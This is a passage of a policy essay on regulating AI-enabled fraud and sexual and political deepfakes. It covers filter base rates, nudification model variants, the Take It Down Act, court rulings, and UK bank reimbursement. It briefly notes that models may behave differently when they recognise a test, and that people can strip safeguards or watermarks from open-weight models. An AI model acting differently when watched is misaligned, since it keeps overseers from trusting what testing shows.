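The top row plausibly represents requests for business emails, and the bottom row may be closer to requests to undress a person in a photograph, but nobody knows the real proportions. A test before release can measure how often a filter catches fraud and how often it flags honest requests, but not how many of the company's future customers will be fraudsters. Without that number, a developer can't say how many of the filter's alarms will be worth acting on.

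Heiding and colleagues also used AI to detect phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. This is weak evidence against the claim that phishing emails are ordinary emails, because the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%. At that rate, a filter on a million mostly honest requests would wrongly flag about 150,000 of them.

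Phishing is also easier to detect at the receiving end. The victim's email provider can check the sender's address, follow the link and see whether thousands of other people have received the same message. If the provider flags a legitimate email by mistake, it usually goes to the junk folder, where the recipient can still find it. This is a strong reason to make email providers the main defence against phishing.

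### What happens outside the model

Scammers need a way to reach victims and collect their money, and a model provides neither. Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders who had worked in or with scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of trafficking. The insiders said that low-level workers find targets and win their trust. In one operation of about 300 people that the researchers examined closely, 87% of the staff did this work. Senior staff take over when it is time to extract money, because they don't trust anyone else with that stage.

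The other parts of the business are cheap. Workers set up profiles with purchased identities that cost $70 to $100, and one said that a copy of an investment website, including its source code, cost a little over $200. Workers also screen targets for wealth and loneliness, and drop those who keep expressing doubts. The same affectionate message could therefore lead one recipient to lose her savings and only annoy another.

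Whether a spear phishing email works also depends on its recipient. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey on how workplace details affect AI-written phishing, starts from the observation that a message has to suit the recipient's job and avoid details that give it away. Its participants knew the phishing was simulated and only stated what they would do, so even this kind of study can't show how many employees would click at work, and a test that examines only the model's text can show much less.

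An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute makes the same argument about harm in general, using Hurricane Katrina as its example. The authorities spent $14.5 billion on flood defences around New Orleans after the hurricane, but the essay argues that the failed levee was only one cause of the deaths, along with weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure. If each company reduces the danger from its own component, nobody may check whether fewer people are being hurt. The essay recommends starting risk assessments with the harm and then identifying who could best prevent it.

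That approach can still place responsibility on the toolmaker. The same essay points out that car manufacturers have to plan for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even when the law or a contract forbids such abuse. A company that puts an image editor under every photograph on a social network can also foresee ordinary abuse of that tool.

### Small, specialised and altered models

Pre-deployment testing of frontier models misses much of the software behind sexual deepfakes, because other people make it after the original developer has finished. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 downloadable model variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. The tag almost always meant that the variant could produce realistic pictures of a particular person. Users downloaded these variants about 14.9 million times between November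 2022 and the end of 2024.

Hawkins and colleagues examined Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open-weight image models, and found 2,083 variants that targeted identifiable people. Most were small add-ons made with low-rank adaptation, which takes only about 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a good home computer. About 96% of the variants depicted women. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

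The researchers read only the variants' names, tags, descriptions and download counts, and for ethical reasons made no images, so they don't know how many variants people used to make nudes. About 15% of the "Celebrity" variants were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% were tagged "nude", but Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to be discreet. The count also excludes variants that people share privately.

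The developer of the original image model could have tested it thoroughly without finding this problem, because the model may be unable to draw that person until someone adds the 20 pictures.

Ding and colleagues show how many other companies are involved. They combined more than a hundred sources into a map of the technology behind AI-made NCII. The map has 11 categories, grouped into five roles.

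| Role | Technologies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, apps and other interfaces | Variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux |
| Distribution | Social media, messaging services, dedicated websites | MrDeepFakes, a site with more than 650,000 users |
| Discovery | Deepfake forums, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could undress women in pictures, some only down to a bikini |
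| Infrastructure | Sites that host models and code; cloud, domain and sign-in services | Amazon and Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudification sites, and 53 used Google's sign-in |
| Payment | Card companies, payment apps, cryptocurrency | Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, which 47 state attorneys general asked to drop sellers of such tools |

Pressure on these companies can work. MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 after an unnamed service provider cut it off. But pressure can also just move the problem to another site. When Civitai banned models of real people that spring, users copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, which also hosts shared models.

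Operators of nudification apps usually don't disclose which model they use, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced the apps to their underlying models. Mantzarlis found two sites that labelled their model as Qwen, but these are unusual. A regulator who wanted to hold the original developer responsible would often not know who that was.

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) argues that safeguards on models that companies host are modestly effective, but that skilled users can switch to open-weight models, so governments should concentrate on the effects of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor would draw the same conclusion. But Rescorla also warns that people can spread AI-made content through existing channels and that much of it can't be reliably detected, so defences outside the model may be necessary but not very effective.

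### What happens after release

Products also change after testers have finished. Ding and colleagues note that when X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers in January 2026, people without a subscription could still use the same model through Grok's website and app. A company that tests one of these routes learns little about the others. Business customers can also give a model new instructions or connect it to tools for sending email and browsing the web, which let it do things it could not do in the original test. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

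Some misuse becomes visible only once criminals start using AI. From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 of their insiders about AI, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT every day. Thirty mentioned using software that hides a user's location. Workers used the chatbot to polish drafts, translate messages into languages they didn't speak, and suggest replies to victims. The insiders said full automation was still too expensive because trafficked workers cost less than commercial AI. A pre-release tester would be unlikely to think of that comparison, and it may change quickly as AI gets cheaper.

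These habits could reveal a scammer. One request to make a message warmer is not evidence of a scam, but an account that makes such requests all day, for a dozen recipients who each know the sender by a different name, is much more suspicious. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that finding such accounts afterwards is easier than judging each request as it arrives, because investigators can examine hundreds of requests and sometimes compare them with a known attack.

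The arithmetic supports them. Suppose the 10,098 alarms in the earlier example go through a second check that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently. It would still flag 98 of the 99 frauds but only about 100 of the honest requests, so about half the remaining alarms would be frauds. A third check would raise that share to 99%. Real checks are never fully independent, since a novelist writing about a romance scam would look suspicious to all of them. But several weak signs from the same account can still add up to good evidence.

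Companies can monitor only the models they host, and outsiders know little about how well that monitoring works. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers published almost nothing on the subject. The best example they could find was a blog post about Microsoft's and OpenAI's efforts against hacking groups. They want companies to publish regular reports on misuse. The narrow laws do not require such reports for fraud or sexual images.

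### Fraud and nudification compared

The use-based view fits fraud very well. A scammer's request looks ordinary, false alarms do considerable harm, and email providers, telephone companies and banks all have a chance to stop the fraud later. The developer still has a modest role, because it can refuse the more obvious requests and close the accounts of scammers it discovers.

That explanation fits nudification poorly, because the image itself shows much of the wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as an exception to their rule, along with child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They withdrew the NCII exception after a reader objected, because a model has no way to determine whether the person in a photograph has consented and can refuse NCII only by refusing all intimate images. But they added that many developers refuse all nudes and that this is a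 worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any emails would be absurd.

I think that correction is logically right but leaves little practical disagreement. A company can't tell from a request whether the person pictured consented, just as it can't tell whether a user intends fraud. But it loses little by assuming the worst about consent and refusing to undress real people in images. With CSAM, consent doesn't matter at all, because the image is wrong whatever the user plans to do with it.

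The distinction between regulating a model and regulating a use matters less for a nudification app, because the app has one main use, which the company selling it chose. Ding and colleagues read Minnesota's law, now on hold, as covering apps and websites but not the underlying models, so a supporter of use-based regulation could accept such a law. The disagreement is over general image tools like Grok's and over open-weight models, whose developers can't refuse requests once people have downloaded the models.

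Political deepfakes are closer to fraud. The picture shows a real candidate, but whether it deceives anyone depends on the caption, the audience and how near the election is.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the 2024 essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a legal principle that could help sort the cases by putting the duty on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. For phishing that is probably the email provider, and for nudes of real people it is the company that runs the image tool.

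Their more recent work is also less opposed to laws on present harms than its use in the debate might suggest. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) objects most strongly to measures that act on harms nobody has yet seen, restrict companies that aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal legislative process. The EU's ban on nudification tools restricts toolmakers, but it responds to documented abuse and went through Parliament and the Council. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of the 2025 essay similarly says that the essay's argument does not extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes.

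### How far the limits apply to catastrophic misuse

Several of these limits affect tests for weapons and hacking too. A question about growing cells in a laboratory may come from a vaccine researcher, people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and some dangerous systems are small and specialised. The proportion of harmful requests is also far lower than for fraud, so almost every alarm about biology will be false. But a company can tolerate those false alarms more easily, because few customers ask about pathogens. The user's intent also matters less if a capability evaluation can show that the model lacks the skill altogether.

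Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so they want governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. In 2024 they also wrote that information on making pathogens was already easy to find online. The virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview weakens that claim, because biologists who used the model made significantly fewer critical errors than those who had only the internet. The trial doesn't weaken their point about materials, equipment and skill, because participants wrote protocols and did no laboratory work.

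Real attacks test DNA screening far less often than they test email filters. Email providers have improved their filters over decades against a constant supply of real phishing, and they find out quickly when a new trick gets through. Companies that sell DNA hardly ever meet a real attacker, so they have little evidence of how well their screening would work. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest asking trusted experts to try to get past such defences, which would help, but a few exercises can't replace decades of real attacks. For biological weapons, I would want both pre-release tests and controls on materials, since neither is reliable enough alone.

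Hacking is a better case for Narayanan and Kapoor's approach. Attacks are frequent, and defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software first. When the early internet made it easy to spread malicious programs, software companies improved their products and paid outsiders to report flaws, and governments did not restrict computers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful and that teenagers could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI.

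They also accept that tests before release can give defenders time to prepare. One example is Anthropic's decision to offer Mythos Preview first to companies that would repair their own software, a programme they call important but insufficient. They think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so the value of the delay depends on how many flaws defenders fix in those months. A similar delay would do very little to prevent romance scams, because the scam compounds already have adequate tools.

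## Whether separate laws on deepfakes and scams work

Defenders of narrow safety laws and supporters of use-based regulation both rely on other laws to deal with deepfakes and scams. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025 to address sexual images. Several state laws on political deepfakes have failed in court. Some of the clearest results on scams come from a British rule for banks that applies whether or not the scammer used AI.

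### The crime of publishing a sexual deepfake

The Take It Down Act creates a crime for individuals and a removal duty for platforms. The criminal provision took effect when President Trump signed the act in May 2025. It bans publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. Publishing a deepfake of an adult is a crime only if what it shows is not a matter of public concern and the offender meant to cause harm or did cause it, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. For a minor, the offender need only have meant to abuse or harass the child or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors.

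James Strahler of Ohio pleaded guilty in April 2026 and is believed to be the first person convicted under the act. He had sent at least six women harassing messages that included real and AI-made nudes, and had posted AI-made sexual images of boys from his community. The Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes* reports that he had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone. With that many tools, a refusal by any one company would hardly have slowed him down.

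Strahler received 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The act's maximum sentences are low, so most of that must be for his other crimes, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse, both of which prosecutors could have charged before the act existed. He was also unusually easy to catch because he phoned his victims and left voicemails. Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warn that such prosecutions are getting harder.

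A second case depended more on the new law. In June 2026 federal agents seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. The Justice Department calls this the first seizure of a domain under the act. Although the suspect was in France, an American court could act against the sites because an American company runs the .com registry. Seizing an address registered under another country's domain would have been harder.

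The act does not make it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult and keep it private. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) calls this a loophole and notes that Britain, South Korea and Australia have made creation a crime. A ban on creation is hard to enforce against someone who never shares the image, but it would let police act before the image spreads.

### Has the crime deterred anyone?

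The best study of deterrence so far is discouraging, though it covers only the act's first months. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) followed three forums from November 2024 to September 2025 and looked for changes after two events a week apart: the House's April 2025 vote for the act and the closure of the MrDeepfakes site.

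For each forum, they combined activity in other pornographic sections to estimate how busy the deepfake sections would have been without the two events. Actual activity was higher than the estimate on all three:

- On the first forum, the section for fakes had about 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more newly active contributors.
- On the second, the "AI-generated" category had about 103 more posts a week, while two related categories showed no significant change.
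- On 4chan, a board for sexual requests had about 3,294 more posts a week.

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake. Most seemed to concern private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

These figures do not show that the act caused the growth. AI image tools were improving and spreading throughout the period, which would have raised activity in the deepfake sections but not in the sections used for comparison. On the first forum, the rise began in March, before either event. The closure of MrDeepfakes, a major site, probably also sent some of its users to these forums. The study does show no visible decline after the new crime took effect and the site closed, but its data end almost eight months before platforms had to remove anything.

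Some users of these forums know what the law covers. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) quotes a 4chan comment from August 2025 in which a user compared the Take It Down Act with British law and concluded that users in Britain were "safe for now". Such users may believe that the law applies to other people or that nobody will enforce it. The study concludes that action by platforms helps, but not enough unless providers coordinate.

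### Removal within 48 hours

The act's second part has applied since May 19, 2026. It covers public websites and apps that mainly host material from users, as well as sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. A covered platform must offer a way to request removal, take the image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

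The FTC enforces this part. In the week before the deadline, its chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X, to remind them of their duties. The FTC (2026) also opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore requests or offer no way to make them.

At about the same time, the agency sent warnings to 12 nudification sites. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the sites face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. As worded, the letters are not a formal finding that a site broke the law. In them, the FTC objects that the sites have no process for removing images that appear on them, but it doesn't treat making the images as a violation. A nudification site that sends each picture privately to the user who ordered it could argue that it publishes nothing and so has nothing to remove.

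In late September, the FTC was still inviting complaints through *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The agency does not appear to have taken any platform to court over the removal duty so far. This may be because platforms are complying, investigations are under way, or the agency has other priorities.

No public figures show how often platforms meet the 48-hour deadline. The act does not require platforms to publish any. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks them to include requests under the act in their regular transparency reports.

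An experiment on X from before the deadline gives some reason for optimism, because it showed that X could remove AI-made nudes within 48 hours when it had a legal reason to do so. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), researchers uploaded 50 AI-made nudes of people who do not exist and reported them while posing as the people shown. They reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others in three weeks. The samples are small, but chance could not plausibly explain such a difference.

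But the new duty may not work as well as copyright law. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its legal protection, and the copyright owner can then sue for damages. Under the Take It Down Act, only the FTC can act against the platform, so enforcement depends heavily on the agency's resources and political priorities.

The process is also hard on victims. Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting systems of Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search as a victim would. They found confusing categories and several overlapping routes, and in some cases the platform hid the image only from the person who reported it. Most of the platforms leave a reported image visible while they consider the request. The review did not measure how quickly platforms remove images, but a victim who cannot find the right form may never file the request that starts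 the 48-hour deadline.

Even a platform that complies fully removes the image only from its own service. The victim has to find and report every other copy. Companies can recognise copies by hashing, which turns each image into a short code that they can compare with others. With the simplest kind of hash, even a small crop produces a different code, and the act covers only identical copies. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* points out that many images circulate in private groups through disappearing messages, where the victim never sees them, or on sites unlikely to cooperate.

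### The risk of false notices

Anyone who wants a lawful picture or video removed could falsely claim that it is an intimate image. The act makes this fairly easy, because a request needs only a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details and a brief statement that the person did not consent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that platforms do not have to check whether the claim is true or who is making it. Unlike copyright law, the act gives the person who posted the image no right to contest the removal or have the image restored.

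The penalties also favour removal. A platform that ignores a valid request risks a $53,088 penalty, while the act shields it from claims over material it removes in good faith. If the FTC imposed the full penalty for every violation, ignoring a request that a moderator thinks has a 1% chance of being valid would have an expected cost of about $531, while removing a lawful post would usually cost the platform almost nothing.

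The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a national helpline for victims, also warns that the act's lack of safeguards makes it "highly susceptible to abuse", as Harlan and colleagues report. Miers (2025) goes further in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calling the act "a weapon of mass censorship". Critics can also point to President Trump's statement to Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

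Nobody has yet published a count of false requests under the act, but they are a real risk for journalists, sex workers who post their own pictures and anyone who runs a site about a powerful person. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the poster ask for a review after the removal, and keep the 48-hour deadline so that victims don't have to wait longer.

### The right to sue

The DEFIANCE Act would close part of the gap on creation. Under the terms set out in Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), the person shown in a sexual deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The defendant must have known that the person did not consent, or recklessly ignored that possibility. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual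 assault, stalking or harassment. The victim would have ten years to sue.

The Senate passed the bill on January 13, 2026, but the House has not voted on it. Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on November 17 to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). If the House does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

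A right to sue helps a victim who can afford a lawyer and knows who made the image, such as a former partner. It does little against an anonymous user abroad or a schoolboy with no money. The bill also does not require AI companies to test or safeguard their tools. Harlan and colleagues describe a Senate intelligence bill that would instead use the government's purchasing power, by making intelligence agencies check AI models for safeguards against CSAM and intimate images and remove applications that lack them. The intelligence bill passed committee in May 2026. It would directly affect only companies that want contracts with those agencies, and few makers of nudification apps want them.

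### Political deepfakes in American courts

Many political deepfakes are jokes or criticism, which the First Amendment protects especially strongly, so courts hold laws on political deepfakes to a much higher standard than laws on sexual images.

The leading case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody campaign advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her own candidacy. Elon Musk shared it, Governor Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and California passed two laws that September.

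AB 2839 allowed lawsuits over "materially deceptive" election content distributed in the 120 days before an election. Anyone who received the content could sue, including people it did not depict. The law exempted satire only if it carried a label. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", as the Associated Press (2024) reported. He struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

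Mendez reasoned that because the law singled out speech for its content, California had to meet the hardest constitutional test, strict scrutiny. This requires a compelling reason for a law and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling reason. But he found that the law was not the least restrictive way to do so, and that it both censored and compelled speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025).

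Candidates already had less restrictive remedies than AB 2839. They can answer a false video publicly or, if it does serious damage, sue for defamation. AB 2839 went further than defamation law because it covered content that was merely likely to hurt a candidate's electoral prospects, as effective satire usually is.

The label did not keep Mendez from blocking most of the law in his 2024 order. Its text had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the video, and on Kohls's parody it would have filled the screen. He left in force only a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio recordings, which was less of a burden.

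The second law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. Mendez rejected this one because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post and that states cannot override. "They don’t have anything to do with these videos," he said of the platforms, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*.

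Congress can make exceptions to Section 230 because it is a federal statute. This helps explain why a federal law can require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours, when a state could not require them to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours. Section 230 would not block a federal version of AB 2655, but the law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

In early 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii struck down that state's law on similar free-speech grounds. The law made it an offence to distribute deceptive AI media with reckless disregard for the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or changing how people voted. Most political speech is meant to change votes, so this standard gives speakers little idea of what is allowed. A court has reportedly ruled against Montana's law too. Both laws allowed deepfakes that carried a disclaimer, so such an exemption does not reliably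 save a law that punishes unlabelled political speech.

Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that these results follow from the Supreme Court's approach to platforms. Over several decades, the Court has come to treat a platform's decisions about what to carry, rank or label as editorial choices like a newspaper's. Under this approach, a law that requires a platform to remove or label deepfakes interferes with the platform's speech as well as the user's. Mei also thinks existing First Amendment exceptions do not easily cover sexual deepfakes of adults. If courts agreed, they could strike down parts of the Take It Down Act, though state courts have upheld comparable laws on intimate images.

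### Labels instead of bans

A narrower disclosure rule is more likely to survive in American courts. The Supreme Court has long allowed laws that require political advertisements to name who paid for them. A rule requiring campaigns and political committees to disclose AI-made voices in paid advertisements would resemble those laws and would not apply to a parodist like Kohls. But it would miss many of the deepfakes people worry about, since people who post anonymously are the least likely to comply.

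The European Union requires labels on political deepfakes rather than banning them. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide AI generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect, with some extra time for systems that were already on the market. The article also requires businesses and other professional users who publish a deepfake to disclose that it is AI-made. For evidently satirical or artistic works, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough. For most companies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

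A consultant who commissioned a fake recording of a candidate in Europe would have to disclose that it was fake, but a private citizen who made the same recording would not, because the act's rules for users do not cover personal use. The machine-readable mark is meant to help in that case, since a platform could detect it even if the user said nothing. But someone with an open-weight model may be able to turn the marking off, and recording a video from a screen can remove some kinds of mark.

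The duties are too recent for good evidence of their effect on elections. Research suggests that labelling a deepfake may not remove its influence, even on viewers who believe the label. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants who were warned that the video was fake still relied on the confession, including some who believed the warning.

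### What deepfakes do to voters

Studies have found that political deepfakes can deceive people, but they have not found that deepfakes changed an election result. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed invented political scandals in different formats to more than 5,000 Americans. The deepfake video convinced nearly half of those who saw it, but audio and text versions of the same story were about as convincing. The technology may matter less than the false story itself, which would be a problem for a law that applies only to AI-made content.

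Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar conclusion when they examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. Half were not meant to deceive anyone, and they thought most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. They studied cases that had attracted attention, so their collection leaves out messages sent quietly to small groups. A shift too small for any of these studies to detect could also decide a close election.

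This weak evidence makes the laws harder to defend. A state that wants to restrict political speech has to show that the restriction is necessary, which is hard without evidence of how many votes deepfakes could change. Sexual deepfakes, by contrast, harm the person shown no matter how many people believe the image is real.

### The New Hampshire robocall and the FCC

Laws on telephone calls have fared better because they restrict how a message reaches people, whatever its content. On February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers who use them generally need the recipient's prior consent. The FCC can fine violators, state attorneys general can sue, and recipients can claim $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

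The FCC could make this change quickly because it only had to interpret an existing law. It also did not have to decide whether a message was satire or would mislead voters, because a cloned-voice robocall made without the recipient's consent generally breaks the rule even if every word is true.

The agency fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, $6 million without relying on the ruling. It used a different law, which bans falsifying caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, because the calls displayed the number of a former state Democratic Party chair. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and check its customers more strictly.

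New Hampshire charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. Kramer admitted commissioning the calls but said they were meant as a warning about AI. His lawyers also argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it. Kramer told reporters that he would not pay the FCC's fine. The phone company's settlement may do more to prevent similar calls than the prosecution or the fine, because the company still has a business to protect.

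The FCC's ruling helps less with ordinary scams. A consent rule will not deter a criminal who clones a grandson's voice, because that criminal is already committing fraud. The ruling gives phone companies and regulators another reason to block mass robocalls, but it probably does not cover calls made through internet messaging apps. Distress scams are a very small part of the AI-related losses the FBI records.

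### Impersonation and scam advertisements

The FTC's Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses, in force since April 2024, covers more kinds of fraud. It bans scammers from posing as a company or public agency by any means, and lets the FTC seek refunds and civil penalties in federal court. That power matters because a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away the agency's main way of recovering money for victims.

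The rule does not cover someone who poses as a relative or a romantic partner. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals. An early version would also have covered firms that supply goods or services they know, or have reason to know, a customer will use for impersonation, so a voice-cloning company that ignored obvious warning signs could have been liable. The extension does not appear to have taken effect.

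In September 2026 the agency asked for public comment on whether to update the rule, or take other action, to address platforms' "ad-optimization practices" that may further impersonation scams, according to Newsroom America. Ad-optimization systems learn which users respond to an advertisement and find more people like them. If a pensioner clicks on a fake investment offer with a celebrity deepfake, the system may show her similar advertisements.

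Reuters reported in November 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too inclusive. According to the documents, the company generally banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged other suspicious advertisers more. Unlike an email provider dealing with phishing, a platform that earns money from suspicious advertisements has a financial reason to tolerate them.

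A rule on advertising systems would reach investment scams before the victim sends anything, and it would apply to companies that American regulators can find. But a request for comment is several steps from a rule, and platforms would probably argue that Section 230 protects them. The FTC could reply that it was regulating how a company targets its own advertising, not what its users write.

### Making banks pay

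Since October 7, 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a scammer tricks someone into making a transfer. American banks generally have to refund payments that a customer did not authorise, but not those a customer was tricked into making.

The British rule works as follows:

- The victim's bank refunds up to £85,000, usually within five business days, and may deduct up to £100.
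- The firm that received the money pays half the cost.
- The bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

Splitting the cost gives the receiving firm a reason to look for customers who open accounts for criminals. Before the rule, that firm usually lost little when a scammer used one of its accounts. Neither firm has to know whether a human or a chatbot wrote the scam messages.

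The rule has helped victims recover more money. In its first nine months, firms returned about 88% of the losses in claims it covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. In 2023, under the earlier, partly voluntary system, victims got back about two-thirds of their losses. The two figures do not cover exactly the same claims, but the improvement is large.

It is less clear that the rule has reduced fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that cases fell by 8% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, but losses rose by 12% to about £258 million. Banks may be stopping more small scams while criminals concentrate on larger ones. There is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the rule.

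The rule also leaves out much of the most expensive fraud. It covers transfers within the United Kingdom, but not international payments or cryptocurrency. In a typical cryptocurrency scam, the victim moves money to their own account at an exchange and then sends cryptocurrency to the criminals. The rule covers neither transfer, because the first goes to the victim's own account and the second is in cryptocurrency. An American rule with the same limits would miss many of the investment scams that make up most of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures.

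British banks complain, with some reason, that they pay for frauds that begin elsewhere. UK Finance says about two-thirds of these cases start online, but social media companies do not share the reimbursement costs. Refunds also cannot compensate a victim for months of a false romance. Even so, the reimbursement rule measurably helps people whom no model safeguard protected, and it will keep working if scammers switch to another chatbot.

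### Duties and gaps

| Harm and rule | Who carries the duty | When it applies | Evidence of effect | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes: US crime | The person who publishes | After publication | One known conviction and one domain seizure; no visible fall in activity on three forums | Private creation of images of adults; anonymous offenders |
| Sexual deepfakes: US removal duty | Platforms | Within 48 hours of a valid request | No public compliance figures; X acted fast on copyright claims | Private groups, uncooperative sites, false notices |
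| Political deepfakes: US state laws | Mostly the person who distributes | Often only near an election | Courts have struck down laws in California and Hawaii | No ban has a secure constitutional basis |
| Political deepfakes: EU labels | AI providers and professional users | When they generate or publish content | Too early to measure | Private users, removed marks, influence despite labels |
| Scams: FCC ruling on AI voices | Callers | Before an automated call | Little direct evidence; the New Hampshire penalties used other rules | Messaging apps, callers abroad |
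| Scams: FTC impersonation rule | The impersonator | During the scam | Lets the FTC seek refunds and penalties | Fake relatives and romances; platforms' advertising systems |
| Scams: UK reimbursement | Sending and receiving payment firms | After the victim pays | About 88% of covered losses returned in the first nine months | Cryptocurrency, foreign transfers, prevention |
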